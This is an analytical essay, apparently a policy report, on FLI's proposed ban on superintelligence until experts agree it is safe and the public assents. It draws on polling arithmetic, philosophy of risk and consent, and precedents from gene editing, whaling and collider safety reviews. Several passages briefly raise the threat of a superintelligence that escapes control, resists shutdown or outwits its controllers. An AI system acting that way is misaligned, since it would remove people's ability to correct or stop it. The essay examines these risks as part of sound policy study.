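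1.96 × √((0.36 × 0.64 + 0.39 × 0.61) / 1,277) ≈ 3.8 points,

so opinion may not have changed at all. By contrast, Quinnipiac's figure for opposition to a local data centre rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, which is too large a change to put down to sampling error.

Comparing different polls is riskier still. In 2023, *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reported that 49% of Americans thought AI development was too fast. AP-NORC found 64% in October 2026. Much of the 15-point difference arises because 19% of the earlier respondents were uncertain, compared with almost none of the later ones. Among people who gave an opinion, the share rose only from about 60% to 65%. A certifying body would have to ask the same question for years.

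Requiring several results in a row reduces the risk of acting on a chance result. Suppose the threshold is 60% and each poll has 1,000 respondents. If true support is 58%, a single poll will reach the threshold about 10% of the time, while five independent polls will all reach it about once in 100,000 attempts. The requirement can also cause delay, because if true support is 62%, all five polls will reach the threshold only about 60% of the time. This calculation covers only sampling error, and repeating a biased question would not remove its bias.

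Support could also collapse after the ban ends, while companies are still developing superintelligence. Lifting the ban for a fixed period of, say, two years would force the government to seek public support again before development could continue. That protection would work only as long as people could still switch the systems off.

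## Whether public assent tests safety or legitimacy

If scientists had already agreed that superintelligence would be developed safely, a public vote would have to add something to their judgement. What it would add is unspecified in FLI's sentence. The answer affects how much voters need to know and whether a government could ever be justified in overruling them.

The requirement of public support has three plausible readings. On the safety reading, the public is a second check on the experts, who may have made a mistake or grown too close to the companies that employ them. On the legitimacy reading, people who would face a grave risk have a right to help decide whether anyone takes it, even if the experts have measured it correctly. On the stability reading, public support matters for practical reasons, because a project that most people oppose will attract protests, lawsuits and hostile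 politicians, and managers under that pressure may hurry or hide problems.

People who study environmental risk have long given similar reasons for consulting the public. The US National Academies, drawing on work by the policy scholar Daniel Fiorino, distinguish a substantive rationale (decisions become more rational), a normative one (public deliberation is part of what democracy means) and an instrumental one (decisions become more legitimate). These correspond roughly to the safety, legitimacy and stability readings. In the instrumental rationale, "legitimate" is mostly about whether people accept a decision, whereas legitimacy here means the right to impose it, which a government can lack even if it persuades people to accept the decision.

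Plenty of evidence shows that opposition can stop a project. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino, then an adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes how local opposition stalled plans for hazardous waste sites and how lawsuits and political disputes delayed standards for toxic chemicals.

### Three test cases

The choice of reading makes no difference when experts and a well-informed public agree. It matters in the following cases.

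| Case | Safety reading | Legitimacy reading | Stability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree it is safe, the public refuses | Look for an error; if there is none, the refusal carries little weight | The ban stays | The ban stays while opponents could disrupt the project |
| The public approves, experts are split | Approval does not make up for the split | Condition met, if voters knew about the split | Condition met for now |
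| The public approves because of a false belief | Approval is no evidence of safety | Condition not met, if the truth would have changed the result | Condition met until people find out |

Suppose experts agree that superintelligence can be built safely, but the public still opposes lifting the ban. If public assent is a test of safety, this opposition is a reason to re-examine the experts' review. Voters might have noticed, for example, that the reviewers all held shares in the developer, and then the review would need repeating. But if a second review without that conflict of interest found nothing wrong, there would be no reason left to keep the ban, and the public would have only a right to be consulted, not a veto.

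If public assent tests legitimacy, people can accept the experts' estimate of the risk and still refuse to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The second gamble has half the expected deaths (0.0005 against 0.001), but someone who especially wants to avoid large disasters could reasonably prefer the first. Voters might also refuse for reasons unrelated to accidents, such as not wanting machines to run their country.

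On the stability reading, whether development may go ahead depends on how much trouble its opponents could cause. A developer working in secret or at a guarded military site could proceed against the same majority that would have stopped a public project. That is hard to reconcile with a condition about public support, so the stability reading can't be the whole meaning of the phrase.

When the public approves but experts are split, the consensus condition keeps the ban in place, whether public approval is meant to test safety or legitimacy. The approval is weak evidence of safety, since a vote can't settle whether a containment method works. It could still be valid as consent. Patients join drug trials whose dangers doctors disagree about, and most people think they are entitled to. This support may not last, however, because the sceptical experts would remind the public of their warnings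 after the first accident.

In the third case, voters approve because they falsely believe engineers could switch off any system instantly. On the legitimacy reading, it matters whether that belief decided the vote. For example, the law might require 60% approval and the vote might reach 66%. If voters making up ten of those percentage points would have voted no had they known the truth, informed support was only 56% and the condition has failed. If only three points would have switched, informed support was 63% and the vote could stand.

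The source of the false belief also matters. If the developer spread it, the vote resembles a contract won by fraud, and the developer shouldn't benefit. If voters had the facts and ignored them, the government has a better case for accepting the result, since every electorate holds some false beliefs. On the stability reading, the source of the belief doesn't matter until someone exposes it, which gives the project's promoters a reason to keep people misinformed.

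### What a second check is worth

The safety reading can be tested with some arithmetic. Suppose experts wrongly clear 10% of dangerous systems, and a public that judges independently blocks half of those. The share of dangerous systems that get through falls to

10% × (1 − 0.5) = 5%.

If the public always follows the experts, the error stays at 10%. A real public would probably follow them in some cases and judge for itself in others. If k is the share of cases in which it follows them, the error is 5% + 5% × k, or 8% when k is 60%.

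This leaves out the safe systems that the public would block, which can make a public veto look more useful than it is. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposals, 200 are dangerous and 800 are safe. Experts clear 20 of the dangerous ones and, we assume, 90% of the safe ones, or 720. The table shows the results if the public then follows the experts, judges for itself with some skill, or decides by coin toss.

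| What the public does | Dangerous systems built | Safe systems built | Dangerous share of those built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the experts | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Blocks 50% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones | 10 | 504 | 1.9% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

The coin halves the experts' error as well as the skilful public does, but only by blocking half of all systems, whether safe or dangerous. A system that passes is therefore no more likely to be safe than it was before the toss. The public is a check on safety only if it is more likely to block a dangerous system than a safe one, and a fall in the error from 10% to 5% doesn't show this.

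The skilful public blocks ten dangerous systems and 216 safe ones, or about 22 safe systems for each dangerous one. If a dangerous system would kill all eight billion people alive, this saves lives overall unless blocking each safe system leads to more than about 370 million deaths (8 billion ÷ 21.6). Blocking a safe system would usually do less harm than losing it permanently, because its developer could improve its case and ask again. All these rates are invented, and in reality there might be only one decision, because a single disaster could rule out any further decisions.

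The public's judgement would not be an independent check on safety if voters learned about superintelligence from the same experts who cleared it, because the experts' mistakes could mislead the voters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the valves failed independently, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The actual chance is far higher, because one fire or one maintenance mistake could ruin them together.

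Voters may also choose experts who already agree with them. Fiorino describes Dorothy Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear power plant in New York State and a runway at Boston's airport, in which people trusted whichever experts supported their side. A public that does this neither follows the experts as a group nor checks their work.

There is better evidence that ordinary people use different standards. *Public participation in hazard management* (1991) describes American risk professionals who judged a hazard mainly by its expected losses over time. The public cared more about long-term effects, unfair siting, lack of personal control and how fast technology was spreading. The two groups might well make different mistakes. But a voter who refuses superintelligence because the risk is unfair hasn't found an error in the experts' estimate of its size. Much of the public's seemingly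 independent check on safety is a judgement about what people should have to put up with.

The public could still catch some errors. Few voters could follow a technical safety case, but many could understand that a reviewer used to work for the developer, or that a panel had chosen its own limit on acceptable risk and presented it as science. A citizens' assembly would be better at this than a referendum, because its members could question the experts directly.

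Requiring public support can also make experts less careful, if they expect the public to catch their mistakes. Suppose they cleared 20% of dangerous systems instead of 10%, and the public blocked half of those. Then 10% would still get through, the same as with careful experts alone.

### The right not to be put at risk

The legitimacy reading starts from the idea that people have rights over their own lives and that others need their permission to endanger them, so it doesn't depend on voters being good judges of technology. In *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asks why people shouldn't be allowed to do whatever they like to one another if they pay full compensation afterwards.

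Nozick thinks fear is part of the reason to prohibit some harmful acts even if the victims would be compensated. Someone who breaks an arm in an accident and receives $2,000 may think the money makes up for it. But if a stranger announced that he might break that person's arm next month and would pay $2,000 if he did, the person would spend the month in dread. Everyone else who heard about such a system would be afraid too, and nobody would compensate the people who worried but were never attacked. Nozick notes that this problem doesn't arise when the victim has agreed in advance.

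He also argues that compensating people after harming them is unfair even when the payment covers their loss, because whoever imposed the harm keeps all the gains. Prior consent lets people bargain, so a public that could refuse superintelligence might demand stricter rules or a share of the profits. If people heard about the project only after it had started, they could only ask for damages, and nobody would be left to pay or receive those if the project killed everyone.

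Hayenhjelm defends a related principle in *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint*, which forbids imposing a risk of reparable harm if the damage would exceed what could realistically be repaired. This applies to outcomes much milder than extinction. Under this principle, a government that could support only five million people who lost their jobs should not allow a project that might put a hundred million out of work.

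Almost everything people do endangers somebody, which is a problem for any right against risk. Nozick asks how small a chance of harm has to be before imposing it no longer violates anyone's rights. One option is to limit expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. But many defenders of rights think that stealing even a penny violates a right, so there is no obvious minimum harm from which to derive a limit. Nozick couldn't find a principled threshold.

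Without a limit, a right against having risks imposed on you would forbid others from driving. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) examines two solutions. One sets a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights. The other lets people override the right if they compensate those they endanger. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to the right unless someone can explain where the threshold lies. *Probability, normalcy and the right against risk imposition* (2024) suggests that the problem comes from treating risk only as probability, and proposes an additional concept based on what would normally happen.

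Sven Ove Hansson's solution, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that people have a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but that this right can be overridden. One person may endanger another by driving because the other may drive too, and both benefit from cars. More generally, exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

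Superintelligence would have trouble passing this test. A handful of companies would impose the risk on billions of people who could never impose a similar one in return, so the exchange could be fair only if the benefits were shared. A government could try to arrange that, perhaps by paying everyone a dividend. A generous enough scheme might satisfy Hansson's test without a vote, since the test doesn't strictly require consent. But somebody has to judge whether the scheme really is to people's advantage, and the companies that would profit from it are poor candidates for that role.

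The paralysis problem makes it hard to say whether a one in a million risk violates anyone's rights, but it does limited damage to the case for a ban today, because no plausible threshold would permit strangers to impose a 10% chance of extinction. The problem matters much more once the consensus condition has been met. If experts agreed that the risk was one in a billion, the right against risk might no longer support a public veto, and the legitimacy reading would need another basis.

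### From individual consent to a public vote

Nozick's argument also calls for permission from each person, which is the wrong kind of consent for FLI's purposes because nobody could obtain it from eight billion people. MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, also thinks actual consent is impossible when a decision affects large numbers of people, though he considers consent the most promising way to justify central decisions that impose risks. He therefore turns to other kinds of consent, and to what a reasonable person would agree to.

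Theories of democratic authority offer a different substitute, a fair procedure for deciding together. The philosopher David Estlund warns against moving too quickly from "she knows best" to "she should be in charge". A nutritionist may know what her neighbour should eat, but that gives her no right to plan his meals. Similarly, scientists could be right that superintelligence is safe without having the authority to decide that everyone will live with it.

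Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough, though. A coin toss is fair, but nobody thinks it should settle questions of war and peace. He argues that a democratic decision has authority partly because the procedure tends to do better than chance, and people with many different outlooks could accept that it does. On his view, the legitimacy of a vote on superintelligence would depend partly on voters having good information, so the safety and legitimacy readings overlap.

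Thomas Christiano, another philosopher of democracy, bases his argument on equality. People share a world, disagree about how to arrange it, and tend to favour arrangements that suit their own interests and experience. If a small group imposes its judgement on everyone else, it treats them as inferiors, even if it means well. This argument supports giving the public a say even if the risk of disaster is tiny, because superintelligence would change how everybody lives.

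The argument for requiring public assent is stronger for superintelligence than for earlier technologies, because nobody could opt out of superintelligence, and if it escaped control, regulators would get no second attempt. People could refuse to buy a television, and governments could regulate cars after seeing what they did. Without these differences, the argument would seem to apply to cars and television too, since they also changed how people live, yet hardly anyone thinks they needed a referendum. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post raised this kind of objection, asking whether any technology, from fire to the mobile phone, had ever met FLI's two conditions.

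Christiano also suggests that citizens should choose a society's aims and experts should work out how to achieve them. That division fits FLI's two conditions well, since the public would decide how much danger to accept and experts would judge whether a containment method works.

### People who cannot or do not agree

A majority can't consent on behalf of a minority. In a country with 50 million voters, a 60% vote to lift the ban would leave 20 million people facing a risk they had rejected, and even a 90% vote would leave five million. Giving each voter a veto wouldn't solve the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a rule of actual consensus would let any resident stop anyone else from driving through town.

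The better reply is that the ban can't be lifted only for the people who want it lifted, so somebody will be overruled whatever happens. A vote at least gives everyone equal influence, but it does not give the majority unlimited power over the rest. By requiring experts to agree that the risk is low, the consensus condition also limits how much danger a majority can impose on people who voted against lifting the ban. Even someone who thinks consent matters more than expertise can therefore reasonably support keeping the ban when the public approves of lifting it but experts are split.

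Children and future people can't consent. Nozick saw this problem in the idea that people trade risks with one another, because a child who dies from someone else's risky activity never benefits from the trade. The fact that every adult once faced the same danger doesn't comfort that child's family.

The usual reply is to ask what such people would agree to, but philosophers disagree about how to work that out. John Rawls and John Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be. Rawls thought they would make the worst outcome as good as possible, and Harsanyi thought they would maximise the average. Suppose that a ban guarantees everyone a life worth 100 points, while lifting it brings a 99% chance of 200 points and a 1% chance of zero. Harsanyi's rule favours lifting the ban, because the expected value is 198 points (0.99 × 200) rather than 100. Rawls's rule favours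 keeping it, because the worst outcome is 100 points with the ban and zero without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that these thought experiments help with real risks at all.

A more practical reply is that keeping the ban leaves later generations the choice to lift it, while extinction can't be reversed. This is a good reason for caution on their behalf, but without some limit it would justify waiting forever.

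The third objection is that a ban also harms people without their consent. If superintelligence would cure a disease, a ban denies that cure to the people who have the disease. The public condition also treats the two sides unequally, because the ban stays if the country splits evenly.

Nozick's examples partly answer the question of compensation. He thinks that neighbours who stop a factory from using a profitable but very dangerous process owe its owner nothing. But a society that forbids a person with epilepsy to drive, for other people's safety, should help with the cost of getting around, because nearly everyone else may drive. AI companies look more like the factory, because they would lose their most profitable option but no one else would be allowed to pursue it either.

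The patients are a harder case. A ban wouldn't make them worse off than they are now, and many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Others reject that distinction and would give full weight to deaths that result from a ban. According to Hardin's press release, controllable AI tools could deliver advances in health without superintelligence. If so, patients would lose less from keeping the ban, but this is a prediction, and the public should hear the evidence for and against it before deciding whether to lift the ban.

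### What the signatories' words support

Most of the signatories' comments about the public fit the legitimacy reading. The press release criticizes companies for pursuing dangerous technology without "broad public consent", a phrase close to the wording of Browne's RUSI commentary. FLI's 2023 letter also addressed who has the right to decide when it objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders".

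Bengio says that researchers must work out scientifically how to design AI that can't harm people, and that "we also need" to give the public a much stronger say in decisions about "our collective future". The "also" suggests that the public's role is separate from the scientists', and his reason for giving the public a say is close to Christiano's. Anthony Aguirre of FLI similarly leaves safety to the scientists when he complains that the companies' path is out of step with what the public wants, what scientists think is safe and what religious leaders feel is right.

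Some signatories mention only safety. Russell called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Jon Wolfsthal, a former official at the US National Security Council, wants no release until "developers and their funders" know that the technology can't escape human control. No one quoted in the press release, including these two, describes the public as the judge of safety. Their comments explain why the statement requires scientific consensus, but not why it also requires public support.

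The best evidence for the stability reading is Kokotajlo's recollection of talk at OpenAI about selling the public on AGI, which he gave in an online exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. This is one person's memory of unnamed colleagues. It also describes how a developer might think about public support, whereas Kokotajlo himself signed because the statement seemed to him like common sense.

If the purpose of public buy-in is stability, winning it through advertising would be acceptable as long as it worked. If the signatories want consent instead, a law based on their statement should use the word "consent" and specify what voters must know before giving it.

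## Earlier prohibitions and safety reviews with similar conditions

Scientists and governments have attached conditions like FLI's to heritable gene editing, commercial whaling, and high-energy particle collisions. These cases show who decided if the conditions had been met and whether meeting them made any difference.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo, so the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. In December 2015, the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China hosted a summit on gene editing in Washington. The twelve organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that any clinical use of heritable editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" researchers had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness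 of the proposed application".

This is close to FLI's sentence but easier to apply, because people could judge a proposal to edit one gene to prevent one disease without deciding about heritable editing in general. FLI's sentence doesn't mention benefits, but the organisers wanted risks balanced against benefits and alternatives, so a terrible disease with no other treatment could justify more risk.

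The organisers also separated research from use. Françoise Baylis, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada and one of the twelve organisers, explained in *Human Gene Editing* (2016) that they endorsed laboratory research on all human cells, subject to legal and ethical oversight. Under their rule, a scientist could edit an embryo but not use it to start a pregnancy, so researchers could collect safety evidence while the restriction stayed in place. FLI's ban covers development itself, and no step in training an AI system separates research from use as clearly as placing an embryo in a womb does.

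In 2015 the summit's organisers judged that no proposed use met their conditions. They cited unexplored safety issues, the small number of compelling cases and the many countries with bans, but did not name anyone to make that judgement later. They asked the academies to create an international forum, and Cicerone, Dzau and colleagues (2015), in *Statement by the Co-Sponsoring Presidents of the Summit on Human Gene Editing*, said they were ready to set one up. A forum could discuss whether there was a consensus, but each country kept the legal authority to decide. The Center for Genetics and Society's commentary at the time, *Human gene editing is a social and political matter*, called the summit's conclusion "inconclusive".

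Just over a year later, a committee of the US National Academies weakened the societal condition. In its February 2017 report, *Human Genome Editing*, the committee concluded that trials might be permissible after much more research, for serious diseases without reasonable alternatives and under strict oversight. It called for continuing reassessment of risks and benefits with broad public participation, but it did not require consensus. A trial could therefore meet the 2017 criteria even if most members of the public who took part in those discussions opposed it.

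In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the CCR5 gene so that they would resist HIV, although doctors already had safer ways to protect the children of an HIV-positive father. He reportedly cited the 2017 report in support of his project. His work met neither of the 2015 conditions, but the summit's organisers had no power to stop him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

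The announcement came on the eve of a second summit, in Hong Kong. The organisers recalled the 2015 position in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018). They condemned the births and still thought trials too risky, but called for a "translational pathway", a series of steps from the laboratory to the first trials. The pathway required attention to societal effects, a much weaker condition than societal consensus.

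This shift divided the people who had written the 2015 conditions. In March 2019, four of the twelve, including Baylis, joined 14 other scientists and ethicists in the journal *Nature* to call for a global moratorium. They proposed that after a fixed period, perhaps five years, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, evaluated the case openly and found broad societal consensus at home. The group left it to national authorities to decide whether that consensus existed. Jennifer Doudna, a pioneer of the editing method CRISPR and another of the twelve, objected that a moratorium has no definite length and offers no path to responsible use.

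Baylis is probably the best-known defender of the societal condition. In a 2017 article and her 2019 book *Altered Inheritance*, she argues that the human genome belongs to everyone, so scientists shouldn't decide by themselves whether to alter it. She wants people to deliberate, take objections seriously and reach a decision that those who disagree can live with, so consensus, for her, doesn't require a unanimous vote.

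Critics reply that a standard nobody can measure gives opponents a permanent veto, and FLI's critics say the same of its conditions. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a difficult example for Baylis because many people objected to it before the first birth in 1978, and most came to accept it once they had seen healthy children. If doctors had waited for consensus, they might never have produced the evidence that led to it. The example is less of a problem for FLI, because a failed attempt at IVF harmed only a few people, who had chosen to try it, while a failed attempt at superintelligence could harm everyone before they could change their minds.

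The organisers of the third summit, in London in March 2023, still called heritable editing unacceptable because it did not meet safety standards and lacked adequate governance. In May 2025, three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year, an American start-up called Preventive announced about $30 million in funding to study whether embryo editing could be safe. Investors can fund research on the safety condition, but there is no comparable programme for the societal condition. The 2019 proposal to let national authorities judge whether the societal condition has been met is about as close as anyone has come to a way of testing it.

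National laws have probably done more than the summit statements to maintain the restriction. About 70 countries prohibit heritable editing outright, and since late 2015 the US Congress has repeatedly barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials with edited embryos. FLI's conditions would also need to be written into law to bind developers. The 2017 report suggests that a committee may later drop a demand for consent and promise only consultation.

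### Commercial whaling

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), through which governments regulate whaling, voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention*, which changed the detailed rules of the whaling treaty, committed members to keeping the ban under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 they would assess its effects on whale stocks and "consider" setting other limits.

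The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* gives two of the reasons for the ban on commercial whaling. Scientific uncertainty made it hard for members to agree on catch limits, and they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Only the scientific problem appears in the text of the ban, so a reader could easily conclude that better science would end the ban.

The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years developing a better way to set limits, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates a catch limit from past catches and estimates of the number of whales. Scientists tested it in 100-year simulations of whale populations, including cases in which the data were badly wrong. If a stock falls below 54% of its estimated size before whaling, the limit is zero. The scientists looked for a rule that would be safe even if their estimates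 were wrong, and this approach would suit the consensus condition too.

Philip Hammond, the Scientific Committee's chair, resigned in 1993 because the International Whaling Commission had not adopted the procedure his committee had unanimously recommended. The Commission accepted and endorsed the procedure the following year, but its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) reaffirmed that nobody should use it until members had added a larger Revised Management Scheme, including rules for inspectors and observers, to the schedule.

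Opponents of whaling had a good reason to insist on inspection. A catch limit protects whales only if crews obey it, and in the early 1990s Russian scientists revealed that the Soviet fleet had concealed about 180,000 kills. The procedure showed that people *can* hunt some whales safely, while inspection was meant to provide evidence that they *will*. The paraphrases of FLI's sentence lose this distinction by replacing "will" with "can".

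Inspection also gave members many more details to argue over, including how many ships should carry international observers, how quickly crews should report kills, whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed, and who should pay. In 2004 the Commission's chair proposed a package that would at first limit whaling to countries' own waters, perhaps for five years. Critics thought its rules on compliance and animal welfare were too weak. Some also objected to linking the new scheme to the end of the ban, which suggests they might have kept the ban even with full inspection.

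Changing the schedule requires three quarters of the votes cast. The ban passed in 1982 with 25 of 32 votes, one more than it needed. The same rule then made the ban very hard to remove, because opponents with more than a quarter of the votes can block any change. In 2005 Japan proposed a version of the scheme that would have lifted the ban, and it received 23 votes in favour and 29 against, with five abstentions. It needed 39 of the 52 votes cast, so 14 opponents would have been enough to defeat it.

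Members declared the talks at an impasse in 2006. In 2018 they voted 41 to 27 against another Japanese proposal, which would have allowed limited hunting of abundant stocks.

The 1982 text only obliged members to *consider* new limits, so the scientific advance didn't lift the whaling ban. It removed one reason for the ban but left the others, including the belief that killing whales is wrong however many there are. FLI's coalition has similarly mixed motives, since signatories such as Moore object to superintelligence on moral grounds.

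Some whaling states avoided the ban. Norway was exempt because it had formally objected to the 1982 decision, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993. According to the *2013 International Whaling Commission Fact Sheet* (2013), Iceland left the Commission in 1992, and Japan, which had withdrawn its objection, began whaling in the Antarctic in 1987/88 under permits for scientific research. According to EBSCO, members grew more frustrated as evidence emerged that many whale species had recovered. Iceland rejoined in 2002. Japan left in 2019, ended its Antarctic hunts and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Japan says it calculates its catch limits with the Commission's method, which the Commission itself does not use.

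Japan stayed in the Commission for 25 years after it accepted the procedure, so a country may tolerate a ban for a long time even if it considers the ban unjustified. When countries left, the damage was limited, because each fleet killed at most a few hundred whales a year and a stock can recover from a small catch. A single country that left a ban on superintelligence could endanger everybody. FLI's conditions would therefore have to look achievable to countries that want the technology, or those countries would have little reason to stay.

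### Particle colliders

After FLI published its statement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos posted a parody that called for a prohibition on supercolliders until there was strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that they wouldn't create a black hole that swallows the universe. Mowshowitz replied that this concern was why physicists had first obtained a scientific consensus and support from Congress. He added that nobody should be allowed to build a collider, even with private money, if scientists did not agree that it was safe from black holes.

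The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre underground ring near Geneva in which the European laboratory CERN collides protons at almost the speed of light. Some theories of extra dimensions implied that it might produce microscopic black holes. Another worry was that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert everything they touched into more strangelets.

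CERN commissioned a safety review from six physicists, five of them from outside the laboratory. In *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) found no danger. Johnson (2009) writes in a law article, *The Black Hole Case*, that their reassurance about black holes depended on the theory of Hawking radiation, which holds that black holes lose mass and that tiny ones vanish almost at once. Nobody had observed this. In 2004 William Unruh, whose earlier work had helped establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it remained an open question whether real black holes emit such radiation. Unruh later said that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate, but CERN now needed a safety argument that would hold even if black holes did not evaporate.

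Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, turned to cosmic rays, particles from space that strike the Earth with at least as much energy as the LHC can produce. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of them hit each square centimetre every second. The Earth has a surface of about 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres and has existed for about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, so the total is

5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²².

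The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two largest detectors over their planned lifetime. Cosmic rays have already caused more than 100,000 times as many collisions on Earth at similar or higher energies without destroying it.

The argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving very fast and might fly through the Earth, whereas one made by two protons colliding head-on could be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings of the University of California and Michelangelo Mangano of CERN calculated that if space-time had five dimensions, a stable black hole could consume the Earth in as little as 300,000 years. They then identified eight white dwarfs dense enough to trap even fast black holes. If cosmic rays produced dangerous black holes, these stars would have been destroyed long ago.

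This was a much better argument than the one from 2003, but the people making it were less independent. Four of the five 2008 reviewers listed CERN as their employer. The fifth listed a Russian institute, though Johnson reports that an earlier version listed him at CERN too. Mangano, one of the reviewers, was also an author of the paper the review relied on. CERN did get an outside opinion from its Scientific Policy Committee, a group of 20 external scientists who advise its governing council. Five of them, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the evidence and endorsed the conclusions in the committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. CERN (2008) reported that the full committee had agreed unanimously.

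The safety claims grew stronger as the evidence passed up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance". Ellis and colleagues found "no conceivable danger", and the policy committee excluded "any possibility" of danger from black holes. CERN's director general, Robert Aymar, called any suggestion of risk "pure fiction". A certifying body should read the original analysis as well as the summaries, because summaries can leave out its qualifications.

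The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga criticized the review, arguing that Giddings and Mangano's reasoning might not hold under a different model of black holes, or for black holes smaller than they had assumed. He proposed raising the collider's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano posted a reply disputing his first argument within 19 days. Johnson thinks few people had both the training and the incentive to check their paper in detail, so the lack of further objections is weaker evidence than it looks.

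Before the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in 2000, Wit Busza and three other physicists wrote the *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* and found no reason for delay. Besides making theoretical arguments, they used the Moon's survival under cosmic rays to calculate upper limits on the risk. In the first version, they described a limit of about 1 in 5,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, pointed out that nobody would find such odds of destroying the Earth comfortable. The figure was an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true risk could well be zero, but a limit offered as sufficient proof of safety has to be low enough to reassure people by itself.

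A second group, from CERN, put the risk from ten years of running the Brookhaven machine below 2 × 10⁻⁸ and claimed that it would therefore be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs. If each carried the maximum risk, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be

1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁸)⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Even for a single ten-year run, the limit allowed 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people. After Kent's criticism, Busza's group withdrew its reassuring descriptions and said it would not decide what risk was acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the collider on the basis of the first version, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again. He recommended agreeing on an acceptable risk well before an experiment and leaving the debate to experts with no stake in it. The same reasoning supports fixing *r*, the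 highest acceptable risk, before anyone counts experts.

No country held a public vote on whether to switch on the LHC. Each member state's government has one vote on CERN's council, which usually decides by simple majority. Physics World reported that Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho had filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the collider. The court dismissed it for lack of jurisdiction, and Johnson found that no court had ruled on the merits of any such case.

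Mowshowitz is therefore right that physicists broadly agreed on safety before the collider started in September 2008. But they didn't agree before CERN committed to building it in the early 1990s. Theorists raised the possibility of black holes at the LHC only around 2001, and both reviews took place while the project was under way. The collider case is still a good precedent for FLI's consensus condition, although FLI's ban covers development, so the equivalent would have been a review before construction. It is a poor precedent for the public condition. Congress funded the Brookhaven collider and contributed to the LHC, but approving a budget is weak evidence that the public had accepted a risk.

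### Whether small tests are possible

These activities differ most from superintelligence in what people can learn from tests that would do little harm if they failed.

| Activity | Small test | Can people undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Heritable editing | Edit cells, animals and embryos that will not become children | Not for an edited child, but the change would spread slowly |
| Whaling | Allow a small catch, then count the whales | Usually, if enough of the stock survives |
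| Colliders | Raise the energy in steps and study cosmic rays | No |
| Superintelligence | Build and study weaker systems | Perhaps not, if the system can resist shutdown |

Whaling is the easiest to test, because a mistaken quota can be corrected the next season. Heritable editing is harder, since a person has to live with any mistake, but the first trials would directly affect only a few families. The collider is the closest comparison to superintelligence because the feared harm was total and permanent. Physicists could still reach a consensus because similar collisions had already happened many times in nature.

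If something has happened *n* times without a disaster, and each occasion was independent and equally risky, the 95% upper limit on the risk per occasion is about 3/*n*. The Earth's record of 100,000 natural LHC experiments would give a limit of 1 in 33,000, leaving aside the gap in the argument about fast-moving black holes. That isn't very reassuring for a risk to the whole planet. The Sun's much larger surface has had about a billion such experiments, which lowers the limit to three in a billion.

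Even these limits need careful interpretation. In a 2005 article in *Nature*, FLI's president, Tegmark, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. Evidence from the Moon or distant white dwarfs largely avoids this problem, since people could still be alive to observe their destruction.

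There are no trials of superintelligence from which to estimate its risk. Researchers can study weaker systems, but a thousand harmless ones would only put an upper limit of about 0.3% on the risk, and that limit would apply to superintelligence only if it were no more dangerous than they were. It may be more dangerous, because it could outwit the people who control it.

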